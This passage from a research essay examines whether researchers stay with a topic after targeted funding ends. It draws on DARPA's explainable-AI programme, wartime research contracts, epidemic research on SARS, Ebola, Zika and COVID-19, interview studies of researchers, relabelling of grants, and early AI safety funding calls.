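Interest in explainable AI grew during the programme. *XAI for Cybersecurity* (2022) cites Google Trends data showing a sharp rise in searches for the term. This is weak evidence about research, because students, journalists and potential customers also use Google.

DARPA probably helped to popularise the name XAI. According to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the abbreviation dates from 2004 but became popular among researchers after DARPA published its account of the programme. The survey traces the idea itself to John McCarthy's work in 1958.

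A popular new name can make a field seem to grow faster than it does. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 papers a year on making AI understandable, and 10% of them use the term "explainable AI". A few years later they publish 2,000 a year, and 60% use the term. A keyword search would show an increase from 100 papers a year to 1,200, although the field had only doubled. A researcher who had always called their work "interpretability" would look like a newcomer after switching to DARPA's term.

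*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that DARPA's programme brought methods for explaining a model's decisions after the fact into the mainstream and left models designed to be understandable from the start as an afterthought. It says DARPA funded methods such as LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simpler model around it, and Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a decision. But both methods appeared in 2016, before the programme's research began, so the programme may have helped them spread but can't have funded their invention.

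*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* also reports growing criticism of the programme's legacy. Critics say that researchers use inconsistent terms and pursue incompatible goals, and that most current systems still fail to help users make sense of AI. A field can grow without solving its original problem, and the unsolved problem may give researchers more reason to stay.

Governments were also becoming interested in explanation. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, and lawyers and computer scientists argued over whether it gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. *Algorithmic Governance for Explainability* (2023) reports no uniform federal law in the United States, but describes four principles for explainable AI that the National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed in 2021. That was the last year of DARPA's programme, so its work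 could have influenced the principles as well as benefited from the attention they brought.

Commercial demand is probably an even larger complication. Banks, hospitals and other organisations were starting to use machine learning for decisions they might have to justify to customers, patients or regulators. The number of machine learning researchers was also growing rapidly, so research on explanation would probably have grown even at a constant share of the field.

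A fairer test would compare the kinds of explanation research that DARPA emphasised with those it largely neglected. If work on explaining decisions after the fact grew faster than work on models that are understandable from the start, and the gap widened after 2017, this would be some evidence of DARPA's influence. It would be far from conclusive, because neural networks were becoming more successful in the same years, and companies that already used them had a strong reason to prefer explanation methods that did not require a new model.

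DARPA most plausibly gave the topic a name, brought researchers together and helped it grow sooner than it otherwise would have. The evidence is too weak to credit the programme with most of the growth. Research on explanation was also easy to continue after 2021, because regulators and companies wanted explanations whether or not DARPA was funding the work.

### What case histories leave out

No systematic study seems to have tracked what DARPA-funded researchers published after their programmes closed. *DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation* (Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy, 2025), a preliminary draft, comes closest. It links the companies and universities that DARPA funded to their patents and later defence contracts, using payment records from 2012 to 2019 obtained under freedom of information law.

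The draft examines whether programme managers favour organisations where they once worked or studied. Those organisations received more money, but also had more patents and citations three years after a project started. Three years is often too early to show what happens after DARPA funding ends, and the study follows organisations rather than individual researchers. It also matches patents and contracts to projects by industry codes, which are too broad to show most changes of topic.

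Case histories can cover much longer stretches of people's careers, as with the Bakers and Carnegie Mellon's vehicle researchers. But a funder can't use them to estimate how common such careers are, because writers choose programmes and people that turned out to be interesting.

Richardson's 18 programmes, twelve of which succeeded, can illustrate the size of the problem. Suppose historians wrote about nine of the successes and only one of the other six programmes. Nine of the ten histories would then be about successes, and a reader might put DARPA's success rate at 90% instead of 67%. Similarly, someone who reads about the 1970s speech programme will learn much more about Reddy and the Bakers than about the engineers who went on to write accounting software.

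Fuchs's study has a similar limitation because it leaves out technologies that disappeared. Two of her four technologies had already entered mainstream chip production, and industry expected the other two to be important. Studying such cases is a sensible way to learn how managers help a technology succeed. Fuchs calls for research on how managers handle technologies that nobody takes over.

DARPA's reviews could provide a better comparison when a programme stops some teams at an early milestone and continues to fund others. Researchers could compare the next ten years of publications from teams that narrowly passed and teams that narrowly failed. They would also have to include later DARPA grants and work that moved into companies or became classified, which DARPA's records and published papers may not show.

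## Wartime and epidemic research after the emergency

In a war or an epidemic, governments can move far more researchers onto a topic than a DARPA programme does, and much of the extra money stops when the emergency ends. The evidence on what happens next is mixed. American places and technologies that received research contracts in the Second World War were still producing more patents 25 years later. But research on SARS, Ebola and Zika began to shrink within a few years of each outbreak.

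### The wartime research office

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) paid American universities and companies to develop radar, weapons and medical treatments during the Second World War, and closed soon afterwards. The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat traced what became of the places and technologies it funded. NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020), a summary of their study, reports that the office signed more than 2,200 contracts worth about $7.4 billion in 2020 prices, more than doubling the government's previous spending on scientific research.

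Gross and Sampat used archival records to list the contracts and the inventions and papers that came from them. They linked the list to U.S. and foreign patent records, and compared patenting in the supported technologies between the United States and other Allied countries. They also compared American counties that received a lot of the money with those that received little.

By 1970, US patenting in the supported technologies was more than 50% higher than in Britain and France. ITIF's *R&D Spending During WWII Spurred a Sustained Wave of Innovation* (2023), which describes a later version of the study, reports that the wave of innovation lasted through the 1970s.

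In the counties and technologies with the most contracts, patenting surged during the war, fell back to its pre-war level when the war ended, and then began a long rise. Someone who checked the figures a few years after the war could have concluded that the contracts had no lasting effect. Most of the studies of grant winners described earlier follow them for about that long.

Most of the later growth came in counties that had already patented heavily in the same technologies before the war. Gross and Sampat therefore conclude that the office set off a process in which the strongest centres of invention pulled further ahead, but did not create those centres. Unlike the lagging technology in the energy model by Acemoglu and colleagues, these places did not have to catch up first.

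According to NBER, universities, federally funded research centres and private inventors became more active in the places and technologies where the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) had concentrated its work. The contracts seem to have left behind people with scientific and technical skills that local industry then used. In communications and electronics manufacturing, places with twice as many OSRD patents in the 1940s had 60 to 65% more jobs in the 1970s.

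Funding after the war was also plentiful. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat credit the office with laying the foundation for post-war innovation policy. MIT's wartime radar laboratory closed at the end of 1945, for example, and the next year the university opened an electronics laboratory that continued some of the same work with military money. The armed forces remained a major customer for electronics throughout the Cold War, and the 1970 comparison comes just before most of the cuts to military funding of universities. The 50% difference therefore reflects both the wartime contracts and decades of later spending.

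The comparison countries also had very different wars. Britain's own large radar programme would make the American effect look smaller, while the German occupation of France would make it look larger. The county comparison avoids this problem, but an office in a hurry would naturally choose the places with the best prospects.

None of these figures shows whether individual scientists stayed with their wartime topics. The physicist Edward Purcell worked on radar at MIT and then returned to basic physics at Harvard, where he used skills from his radar work to help discover nuclear magnetic resonance. A study of individuals would record him as leaving the topic, even though a count of patents by county and technology could show radar research thriving around Boston.

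### Research on SARS, Ebola and Zika

SARS, a severe respiratory disease caused by a previously unknown coronavirus, appeared in southern China in late 2002, and health authorities had contained it by July 2003. Kagan, Moran-Gilad and Fire (2020), in *Scientometric trends for coronaviruses and other emerging viral infections*, searched a database of scientific papers for titles that named SARS or one of eight other diseases. Medical publishing was growing quickly, so they measured each disease's share of the literature:

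share = papers with the disease in the title / all papers in medicine and biology that year

SARS's share rose very quickly and fell sharply after 2005. Swine flu followed a similar path after the 2009 pandemic. At their peaks, SARS had about twice Ebola's share and more than 16 times the share of MERS, a related disease that appeared in the Middle East in 2012. Research on HIV and on hepatitis B and C, which affect large numbers of people every year, stayed much steadier.

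How much of the SARS research lasted depends on how broadly one defines the topic. Ohniwa, Kijima and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 as a Research Dynamic Transformer*, counted coronavirus papers in PubMed and the subject terms that its indexers had given them. Dividing their totals by the number of years in each period gives these yearly averages:

| Period | All coronavirus papers | Papers indexed under the SARS virus | Papers indexed under the MERS virus |
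|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2002 | 170 | 0 | – |
| 2003–2006 | 795 | 436 | – |
| 2007–2012 | 514 | 154 | – |
| 2013–2016 | 857 | 75 | 156 |
| 2017–2019 | 850 | 38 | 167 |

The number of papers indexed under the SARS virus fell by 91% between 2003–2006 and 2017–2019. But even in the quiet years before MERS, researchers published three times as many coronavirus papers a year as they had before SARS. Part of that increase comes from the general growth of medical publishing.

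Other coronaviruses then gave researchers new reasons to stay in the field. Coronavirus papers indexed under pigs, which suffer from several of these viruses, rose from 23 a year before SARS to 153 a year in 2017–2019. Work on the mouse hepatitis virus, one of the field's main subjects before SARS, fell from 58 papers a year to 15. Some researchers who had studied it may have moved permanently to the newer viruses.

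Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *How scientific research reacts to international public health emergencies*, report a gentler decline after SARS. They counted 5,685 papers from 2003 to 2019, with a peak of 716 in 2004 and an average of about 310 a year in the other years. They searched abstracts and keywords as well as titles, so they could have counted a paper on another virus if it mentioned SARS as a reason for the research.

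Ebola was an established but small research subject before the West African epidemic of 2014. According to *Do citation trends reflect epidemiologic patterns?*, PubMed recorded 108 items on Ebola in 2013 and 892 in 2014. Zhang and colleagues found that output kept rising until 2016 and then fell. They counted 6,489 Ebola papers, very few of them from before 2000. If researchers had published 108 a year from 2000 to 2013, nearly 5,000 would remain for 2014–2019, or about 830 a year. This estimate is rough because it combines two databases, and an average that includes the peak years is a poor guide to the level in 2019. Still, it suggests that the increase in research lasted more than a year.

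Another Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018, and the World Health Organization declared it an international emergency in July 2019. Publications continued to fall. The data end in 2019, too early to show much response to the declaration, but it seems a new outbreak does not always bring researchers back quickly.

Zika reached Brazil in 2015, and publications about it peaked in 2018, two years after the epidemic ended. Short letters to journals, which take much less time to write and publish, peaked earlier. Delwiche (2021), in *Letters to the editor on the Zika virus*, counted 15 letters in all the years before 2016, then 244 in 2016, 145 in 2017 and 95 in 2018. By the time full papers peaked in 2018, the number of letters had fallen 61% from its 2016 level. Many of the 2018 papers probably reported projects that researchers had begun during the epidemic.

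Funding rose and fell in a similar way. Kagan and colleagues cite Head and colleagues (2020), who found that funding for Ebola, Zika, influenza and coronavirus research was highest after an outbreak.

### Whether epidemic researchers stayed

Kagan and colleagues found that researchers who wrote more than one paper on a disease averaged 3.5 papers on swine flu, 3.8 on SARS and 4.1 on Ebola, compared with 5.2 on hepatitis C and 6.3 on HIV. These figures fit the idea that fewer people build a career on a short epidemic. They also partly reflect how long researchers had to publish, because the data end in early 2019 and researchers could publish on HIV throughout the period.

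Ohniwa and colleagues go further and conclude that most people who took up coronavirus research after an outbreak did so temporarily. They found that researchers who had published coronavirus papers in 2008–2012 were named on only 123 of 3,052 papers (4%) from 2013–2016, after MERS appeared. But they matched people by name and address, so a researcher who had changed university would count as someone new. PubMed also lacked addresses for many authors before 2014.

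Even with perfect matching, the original researchers' share of later papers is a poor measure of how many of them stayed. Suppose 100 researchers each publish one paper a year on a virus, and 10,000 newcomers then join and do the same. The original researchers' share falls to about 1%, although none of them has left.

A small group that stays in the field can also be valuable. Barney Graham's team at the NIH and its collaborators continued to study coronaviruses after public interest in MERS had faded, and in 2017 they published a way to stabilise the protein that the virus uses to enter cells. Several COVID-19 vaccines used the same technique three years later.

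### Scientists who turned to COVID-19

The research response to COVID-19 was far larger than the one to any earlier outbreak. *Collateral damage* counts an average of 900 coronavirus papers a year between 2015 and 2019, 40,584 in 2020 and 62,804 in 2021. Publication rates fell significantly for 16 of the 28 other subjects it tracked. *Covidization and decovidization of the scientific literature and scientific workforce* (Ioannidis, Collins and colleagues, 2024) used a broader database and found 718,660 publications on COVID-19 by August 2024. These had almost 2 million authors, about a tenth of everyone who published in those years.

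Nearly all of the 2 million people who studied COVID-19 were new to coronaviruses. Ohniwa and colleagues identified only 24,745 people who had published on coronaviruses between 2015 and 2019. Even if all of them went on to study COVID-19, they would make up just over 1% of the 2 million. Some newcomers had studied other viruses, but others had worked on subjects as distant as prostate disease and radiotherapy.

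Many researchers who published on COVID-19 probably never changed their main topic. A surgeon, for example, might have written one paper on delayed operations and otherwise continued their usual research. In *The pandemic and changes in early career researchers' career prospects*, a survey of 798 people, 23% said they had changed their focus to pandemic research.

*Public health emergency accelerated research response* reports that a medical research institute in Wisconsin organised COVID-19 teams that had 212 members in late April 2020, and that 53 investigators had left the teams by mid-June.

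COVID-19's share of all scientific publications peaked at 4.7% in September 2021 and had fallen to 1.9% by July 2024, a drop of 60%. Recorded deaths from the disease had fallen by more than 95%, so research declined much more slowly than the emergency. At the database's average output, 1.9% is about 7,000 papers a month, whereas before the pandemic the subject produced 900 a year. Some of the recent papers report older work, and the database covers more journals than PubMed, but the subject was clearly still many times its former size.

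The range of researchers working on COVID-19 narrowed less than the number of papers fell. Ioannidis and colleagues divided science into 174 subfields and looked at the most-cited 2% of researchers in each. The number of subfields in which at least a tenth of these researchers published on COVID-19 fell only from 109 in 2022 to 100 in 2023. The number in which at least half did so fell from 12 in 2021 to four in 2023: emergency and critical care medicine, virology, public health and geriatrics. One paper in a year was enough to count, so a researcher who had mostly returned to an earlier subject could still be included.

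Ioannidis and colleagues also describe a new workforce of more than half a million people who are "highly committed" to COVID-19, because most of the citations to their work are to papers on it. This probably exaggerates their commitment. About 78% of them had published fewer than five full papers in their careers, leaving about 126,000 who had published at least five. A medical student who helped with one COVID-19 study in 2020 and never published again would count as fully committed. Citations also depend on what other people read, so someone who left the subject in 2021 could still get most of their citations from it.

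It is not known how many newcomers returned to their earlier topics, and nobody seems to have published a full count by 2026. In the final version of *Massive covidization and subsequent decovidization of the scientific literature*, Ioannidis and colleagues call for research on what this workforce will do next. A count of those who returned would have to leave out many of the authors, because 43% had fewer than five full papers and may have had no established subject to return to.

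The rewards for staying in COVID-19 research have fallen. COVID-19 was the subject of 65 of the 100 most-cited papers published in 2020, but only five of the top 100 from the first part of 2024. Researchers who had come from distant subjects also faced the pivot penalty that Hill and colleagues measured. But Ioannidis and colleagues point out that teams that reorganised around COVID-19 may find it difficult to return to their previous work.

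### Why some topics lasted longer

Size alone doesn't explain which topics lasted. Of the four earlier outbreaks that Zhang and colleagues studied, swine flu had the largest peak, about 2,200 papers in 2011, but its repeat authors wrote the fewest papers each. COVID-19 research was larger still and lost more than half its share of publications within three years.

Continuing demand seems to matter more. Once SARS had disappeared, there were no new patients to treat and companies had little prospect of selling a vaccine. MERS research was much smaller at its peak, but people continued to catch the disease, and the number of papers indexed under its virus did not fall before 2020. Chikungunya, a painful mosquito-borne disease, keeps breaking out in new places. *Resurgent threat in a changing climate* reports an average of 109 papers a year on it from 2004 to 2013, compared with 768 in 2020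 and 734 in 2021. The wartime technologies had customers in the armed forces and the electronics industry for decades.

A longer emergency also gives people time to train. The SARS outbreak lasted about eight months, so a student who started a PhD on it in 2003 would have finished years after interest peaked. OSRD operated for most of the war, and many of its young scientists had decades of research ahead of them. Kagan and colleagues found that SARS authors had a median of four years' research experience, compared with eight for hepatitis C. People with so little experience would have found it relatively easy to change subject again. The effects of training and demand are hard to separate, because when a disease persists, researchers have both more time to train and more reason to keep studying it.

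Part of the contrast between the war and the epidemics comes from what the studies measured. Gross and Sampat followed broad technologies over a quarter of a century, while most of the epidemic studies followed a single disease for a few years. Research on the SARS virus nearly disappeared, but coronavirus research as a whole stayed well above its old level. A study that counted only patents on a particular wartime radar set would probably have found that they disappeared too.

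None of this evidence can isolate the effect of money. When an epidemic ends, researchers lose grants, but they also lose new patients to study, and journals and the public lose interest. Long COVID, in which symptoms persist for months or years after infection, could provide a better test. In March 2025 the US government ordered cuts to COVID-related research, and up to 45 NIH grants for work on the biology of long COVID may have been cancelled, according to The Sick Times' *RECOVER grants for Long COVID pathobiology research are among those cut* (2025). Patients were still ill, so the research was still needed. One could compare what these researchers did next with the work of long COVID researchers in countries that kept funding the subject, although political hostility would also complicate this comparison.

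## What researchers say about staying with a topic or leaving it

A publication record can show that a researcher changed topic, but not why. In interviews and surveys, researchers describe money as one reason among several. It often determines whether they can afford to follow an interest they already have. Many also say they describe their work differently to suit a funder without changing the work much, which is a problem for studies that rely on publications.

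### Why biomedical researchers change direction

Coburn's *Why researchers change direction* reports on interviews with 21 biomedical scientists from different institutions and countries. Changes of direction between winning a grant and publishing the results were common among them. Almost all of them mentioned serendipity, and several said lucky discoveries had come out of failures. Collaborators also mattered, because people who shared data or expertise saw new possibilities in each other's work. Some changes came from employers, and several interviewees mentioned malaria researchers whose institutions had moved them to COVID-19.

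Money mostly affected how free the scientists were to act on a new idea. Many who changed direction could do so because their funding gave them what Coburn calls "protected space". One scientist compared some funders to trains, which can only go to a fixed destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore. Coburn concludes that funders who want to redirect research probably have to do more than reserve money for a problem. She recommends flexible grants, support for collaboration and more stable careers, so that researchers worry less about their livelihoods when they choose what to study.

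The interviews covered changes during projects, so they are only indirect evidence of what happens after a grant ends. But they show that a researcher can start to leave a funder's topic while still funded. Comparing papers from before and after the grant could make such a departure look like a result of the funding ending.

People outside biomedicine also change topic for personal reasons that a funder's records would not contain. Physics Today's *The promises and perils of a mid-career pivot* describes Nabil Iqbal, a string theorist who became interested in practical problems after volunteering on a COVID-19 task force for the Bangladeshi government. He is now trying out machine learning. A researcher on dark matter and dark energy took up climate adaptation, partly because she had realised how many people climate change would force to migrate.

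### What professors say they would do with a grant

Interviews can't easily separate the effect of a grant from the kind of person who wins it. Myers and Tham (2023) tried to separate the two in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*. They asked professors at about 150 of the largest American research institutions to imagine unexpectedly receiving a grant, whose size and length varied at random. The professors then chose from five options for how the grant would change their work, including taking more risks, expanding current projects and pursuing projects less related to their current work.

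Changing the size or length of a grant by a realistic amount, around 15 to 30%, changed the chance of choosing a particular strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Larger grants made professors more likely to expand what they were already doing, while smaller ones made them more likely to choose less related projects.

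The survey result is compatible with Myers's earlier finding that more money draws NIH scientists to new topics. The NIH offered that money only for particular topics, while the professors in the survey could spend the imaginary grant on any research they liked. A larger grant with no prescribed topic gives a researcher little reason to leave the current one.

Myers and Tham also asked the professors to choose between money and time. They modelled the value of a grant as:

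value = amount^γ × duration^(1 − γ)

The estimate of γ was about 0.8, so the professors valued a 1% increase in money nearly four times as much as a 1% increase in time. On average, they would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year. Under the formula, a sixth year on a five-year, $1 million grant is worth about $45,000.

One likely reason is that the professors expected to find more money when the grant ended. Those with easier access to other funding cared even less about duration. Smaller but longer grants may therefore attract more people who struggle to find money elsewhere. They would benefit from the extra years, but could also find it harder to continue the topic afterwards.

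Myers and Tham conclude that the design of a grant affects who applies more than what winners do. This complicates comparisons between real programmes. They cite a 2011 study by Azoulay and colleagues, in which biomedical scientists with long, flexible grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute changed direction more often than NIH grantees. Part of that difference may come from the scientists rather than the grants. Myers and Tham's own evidence comes from a survey, and people may not behave as they predict. The survey also included no question about what respondents would do once the money had gone.

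### How researchers adapt to funders

Researchers often adjust their topics to win grants. Kladakis, Aagaard and Hansen (2022), in *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain*, interviewed ten biomedical scientists at the University of Copenhagen in 2016. Five worked in a traditional department that was short of money, and five worked at two centres with ten-year grants from a private foundation linked to a drug company.

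The department scientists were moving between topics more than they wanted to. One had worked on a single topic for years but now switched more often to find "hits" with funders. Four of the five could not do the research they would ideally do, and one kept a drawer of ideas for experiments with no funding. Scientists who failed to win grants could keep their posts by teaching more, so they might remain interested in a topic for years without publishing anything on it.

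All five centre scientists said they could largely follow their interests, but they too chose projects with the next grant in mind. One said that a group with ten possible projects would pick the one that best fitted a funding call, even if another was more interesting. Some had moved towards safer or more clinical work.

Kladakis and colleagues compare this with the "negotiated space" that Luukkonen and Thomas (2016) described in their study of university researchers, in which researchers mostly choose topics according to their own preferences but funders influence how they pursue them. If this is right, a targeted grant will often change the emphasis of someone's work more than its subject, so there will be less to reverse when the grant ends.

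The sociologists Grit Laudel and Jochen Gläser have studied how the terms of a grant limit the kinds of research it can support. Franssen, Scholten and colleagues use Laudel and Gläser's model in *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation* (2018). The model takes into account how long a piece of research inherently takes. For example, an experiment may have to wait for animals to breed. A researcher whose topic needs longer than the grant lasts has to find further funding or choose a smaller question.

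Franssen and colleagues used the model to compare five large project grants with three Spinoza prizes, which Dutch researchers receive without proposing a project. The project grants mostly paid for PhD students and postdocs to develop ideas that had already shown promise. The prizewinners spent more of their money on things that could continue after it ran out. A geoscientist wanted to bring genetics into her group, but her institute refused to pay for a new post, so she used the prize to pay the salary for five years on condition that the institute would pay it after that. A prizewinning mathematician spent about half the money hiring a professor who was good at building up a department.

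These prizes go to a few very successful scientists, who can bargain with their institutes in ways that others can't. But ordinary programmes could also use an agreement like the geoscientist's. Swiss centres have a similar requirement: they must plan for permanent posts before their funding ends.

One of the project grants shows how a topic can survive without funding. A mathematician's first proposal failed in 2000, and she put the project aside for two years. She then worked on it for another year, found better evidence that her method would succeed, and won the grant. Researchers who looked only at the years without money could have concluded that she had given up.

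Meirmans (2024), in *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, analysed comments from 53 Swiss and Dutch researchers in the humanities, medicine and natural sciences. Many considered grants of three to five years too short, and some said it was difficult to continue a line of research from one grant to the next. Some also felt that funders' emphasis on past publications kept people in fields where they had already proved themselves. After a targeted grant, this emphasis could lead researchers to return to an old topic because most of their publications are on it.

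### Why people's own accounts can mislead

Coburn, Meirmans, and Kladakis and colleagues interviewed 84 people in total, too few to estimate how often each reason leads someone to change topic. They also spoke mainly to people who still worked in research. Most of the senior researchers in Meirmans's study had won several kinds of funding, and Franssen and colleagues deliberately chose successful groups. Postdocs who left science when a programme ended would probably give different reasons, but these studies are unlikely to include them.

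People also explain their choices after they know how things turned out. In *Selection Mechanisms Underlying High Impact Biomedical Research*, several leading scientists put their success down to luck or to being in the right place at the right time. Some surely were lucky, but others may have forgotten the plans that put them there, or been modest.

Scientists also have reason to present their choices as scientific. Following a surprising result is a more respectable explanation for changing topics than running out of grant money, though both may be true of the same move. Interview studies may therefore understate the importance of money. Scientists who have had little success with funders may instead overstate it, because blaming the funding system is easier than blaming their own work. Kladakis and colleagues acknowledge that they could not judge whether the department scientists were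 less successful because they lacked money or for other reasons. However, the centre scientists agreed that working in a favoured field had helped them.

Meirmans had participants type their comments anonymously to encourage franker answers. One wrote that researchers sometimes win large grants mainly for the income, and spend a small part of the money on the basic research that really interests them. Scientists in *Basic Blue Skies Research in the UK* described similar "game-playing". In such cases, the topic on the grant is a poor guide to what the researcher worked on or wanted to work on.

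None of these studies followed people through the end of a targeted programme. A better study would ask grantees about their plans a year before the money ended and compare their answers with what they were doing five years later. With their plans already on record, grantees would find it much harder to reinterpret their original intentions.

### Relabelling

Researchers also adapt how they describe their work in proposals and papers. Suppose a group studies how wheat roots take up water, and its papers usually mention crop yields. When a funder opens a call on adapting to climate change, the group presents its next experiments as research on drought in a warming climate and wins a grant. It uses the same terms in its papers, so a keyword search would count it as new to climate research. After the call closes, the next funder wants work on food security, and the group goes back to writing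 about crop yields. In the search results, it now appears to have left climate research, although it has studied water uptake in wheat roots throughout.

Something similar happened at the US Department of Agriculture, where a scientist told Grist that an initiative to grow plants without soil "really didn't have anything to do with climate change". Staff had labelled it as climate research to satisfy the Biden administration. The Trump administration then eliminated it, along with other projects that had "CC", for climate change, in front of their names. A count of the department's climate projects would have risen when the initiative got its label and fallen when it closed, even though no climate research had started or stopped.

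Other researchers have kept their work going by removing such labels. Austin Becker, who studies how ports can withstand storms and floods, told Grist that during the first Trump administration "everything that was 'climate' just became 'coastal resilience'". Grist counted 889 new NSF grants that mentioned "climate change" in their titles or summaries in 2023 and 148 in 2025, while mentions of "extreme weather" rose. The agency was also approving fewer climate grants, so it is unclear from these counts how much of the fall was only a change in wording.

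Comparing versions of the same grant largely avoids this problem. BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* describes an analysis that compared the 2024 and 2025 summaries of 1,967 NIH grants. Words related to diversity disappeared at ten times the rate of other words. Some projects may have changed along with their summaries, but the work in a continuing grant is unlikely to have changed that much in a year. Universities are starting to make such editing routine. *GrantCheck* describes an AI tool that helps them fit the wording of applications to new policies.

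Relabelling can make both the growth of a topic and the later return to old topics look larger than they were. Suppose a group's real work on a topic rises from 10% of its papers to 20% during a grant, then falls to 15%. During the grant, another 20% of its papers use the funder's term for work the group would have done anyway. The result then depends on whether the group drops the term afterwards:

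| | Before | During | After | Part of the shift that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real work on the topic | 10% | 20% | 15% | 50% |
| Papers with the term, if the group drops it | 10% | 40% | 15% | 17% |
| Papers with the term, if the group keeps it | 10% | 40% | 35% | 83% |

Relabelling can therefore also exaggerate persistence. Becker's group, for instance, kept the term "coastal resilience" after the first Trump administration ended.

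Studies that compare texts are the most likely to mistake a change in wording for a change in research. In the Swedish study, winners and rejected applicants had both recently described their research in the call's terms, so some of their shift towards the call's topic may have been a change in vocabulary. The British study relies on citations, but researchers can also cite different papers to suit a new description of their work.

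A label can still change how scientists present and organise their research. Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, report that after the United States announced its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, scientists emphasised nanotechnology more in their proposals and research centres added it to their names. Publishers had launched 18 journals on the subject by 1998 and 165 by 2010. In *"Nano" a Gigantic Label* (2003), Mark Ratner, who wrote a book on nanotechnology, complained that scientists were "dressing up" small-scale chemistry, biology and materials science. But Rip and Voß expected the new centres and journals to outlast the excitement.

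In Soft Machines' *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*, the physicist Richard Jones considers what would happen if funding for nanotechnology ended. His first thought was that scientists would relabel their work again and carry on as before. On reflection, he thought two changes would last. Scientists had become used to working across disciplines, and they now placed more value on making devices that did something. Neither change would show up in a count of papers with "nano" in the title.

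New wording can also gradually change the research itself. Ethan Roberts, a technician and union president at the Department of Agriculture, told Grist that colleagues who studied how weather affects soybean diseases now presented their work as research on the diseases. A group that does this for several years may start to choose different experiments. Comparing the organisms, instruments and measurements in its papers over time would be a more reliable test of this than comparing titles and abstracts.

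## What the evidence predicts for AI safety funding calls

AI safety research looks for ways to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or goals their developers didn't intend. It includes experiments on AI models, mathematical theory and policy work. Foundations and AI companies pay for much of it. Funders have issued calls since 2015, but nobody seems to have published a study of what grantees worked on after the money ended, so predictions have to rest mainly on evidence from other fields.

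### The first calls

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, launched the first large AI safety funding call in 2015. Most of the money came from Elon Musk and the rest from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. According to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, nearly 300 teams applied, and FLI planned to give 37 of them about $7 million over up to three years. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts the final total at $6.5 million.

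The winners' earlier work varied widely in how closely it related to AI safety. Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute already worked on keeping very advanced AI in line with human values. Tom Dietterich, then president of the main professional association for AI researchers, proposed to study how AI systems can act cautiously in situations their designers did not foresee. Alex Aiken, a specialist in programming languages, wanted to build AI software with mathematical proofs of its correctness.

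Many of the grants were small. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reports an award of $49,310, which would help keep one part-time researcher employed for a year.

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviews the programme after 18 months and counts 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Staff thought that four projects were especially likely to help the field grow, and that nine others were promising and would probably not have happened without the call. Eight grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism community, which was already worried about AI, and they would probably have done similar work anyway. Staff had also become more concerned about relabelling. They had low confidence in these judgements, and most of the projects were still running.

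The call may also have influenced other funders. An official at the National Science Foundation (NSF) contacted Stuart Russell of Berkeley, one of the 2015 grantees, partly because of an open letter FLI had published. Russell then argued for including similar language in an NSF call. He also found successor funding for his own work from Open Philanthropy, which recommended $5.6 million over five years for a new Berkeley centre he would lead, a longer and much larger commitment than a typical FLI grant.

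The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a second call in 2018. It received 181 applications requesting a total of $47 million and awarded $2 million, according to FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019). *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists the ten winners. Two of them, Stefano Ermon and Owain Evans, had also held 2015 grants. The other 2015 grantees did not necessarily leave the field, since some may have applied unsuccessfully or had other funding.

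The ten winners' public careers show how hard it can be to say who stayed. Evans clearly did, since he now leads a research group in Berkeley that studies deception and other bad behaviour in language models. Ermon, whose 2018 project was on teaching AI systems human values, became best known for work on diffusion models, which generate images and other data, and co-founded a company that builds language models with a similar method. Allan Dafoe moved from a university programme on AI governance to Google DeepMind, where he worked on the same subject. His programme became an independent organisation, which Open Philanthropy has supported, according to the funder's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*.

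Other winners hardly had to change topic. Marcus Hutter had worked on a mathematical theory of general intelligence since about 2000, and used his grant to study how to control such a system. Peter Stone had studied robots that cooperate with unfamiliar teammates since about 2010. Both continued with these subjects, but a count of their later AI safety papers would depend heavily on whether these subjects were considered AI safety. Ten careers are also far too few to estimate how often researchers stay with a funded topic.

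### Later calls and the collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Most later calls are too recent for a follow-up. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme had proposal deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. NSF gave $10.9 million in the first round, which went to 11 projects according to ExecutiveGov. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million to the programme. A three-year project that began in late 2023 would only just have ended, and some of its papers would still be unpublished.

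In December 2023 OpenAI launched *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million call for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The call offered between $100,000 and $2 million to laboratories, nonprofits and individuals. Graduate students could get a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it for computing and research costs. OpenAI especially wanted to attract newcomers and didn't require experience in the field. It dissolved the team behind the call in May 2024, so recipients could not rely on that team for further support.

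Open Philanthropy's own call in 2025 was larger, with plans to spend about $40 million in five months on 21 areas of technical research. It encouraged people who had "barely thought about" these topics to apply, and reported that many researchers had already switched into safety and done good work (Open Philanthropy, 2025). That is an encouraging sign that researchers will enter the field, but it doesn't show how many stayed.

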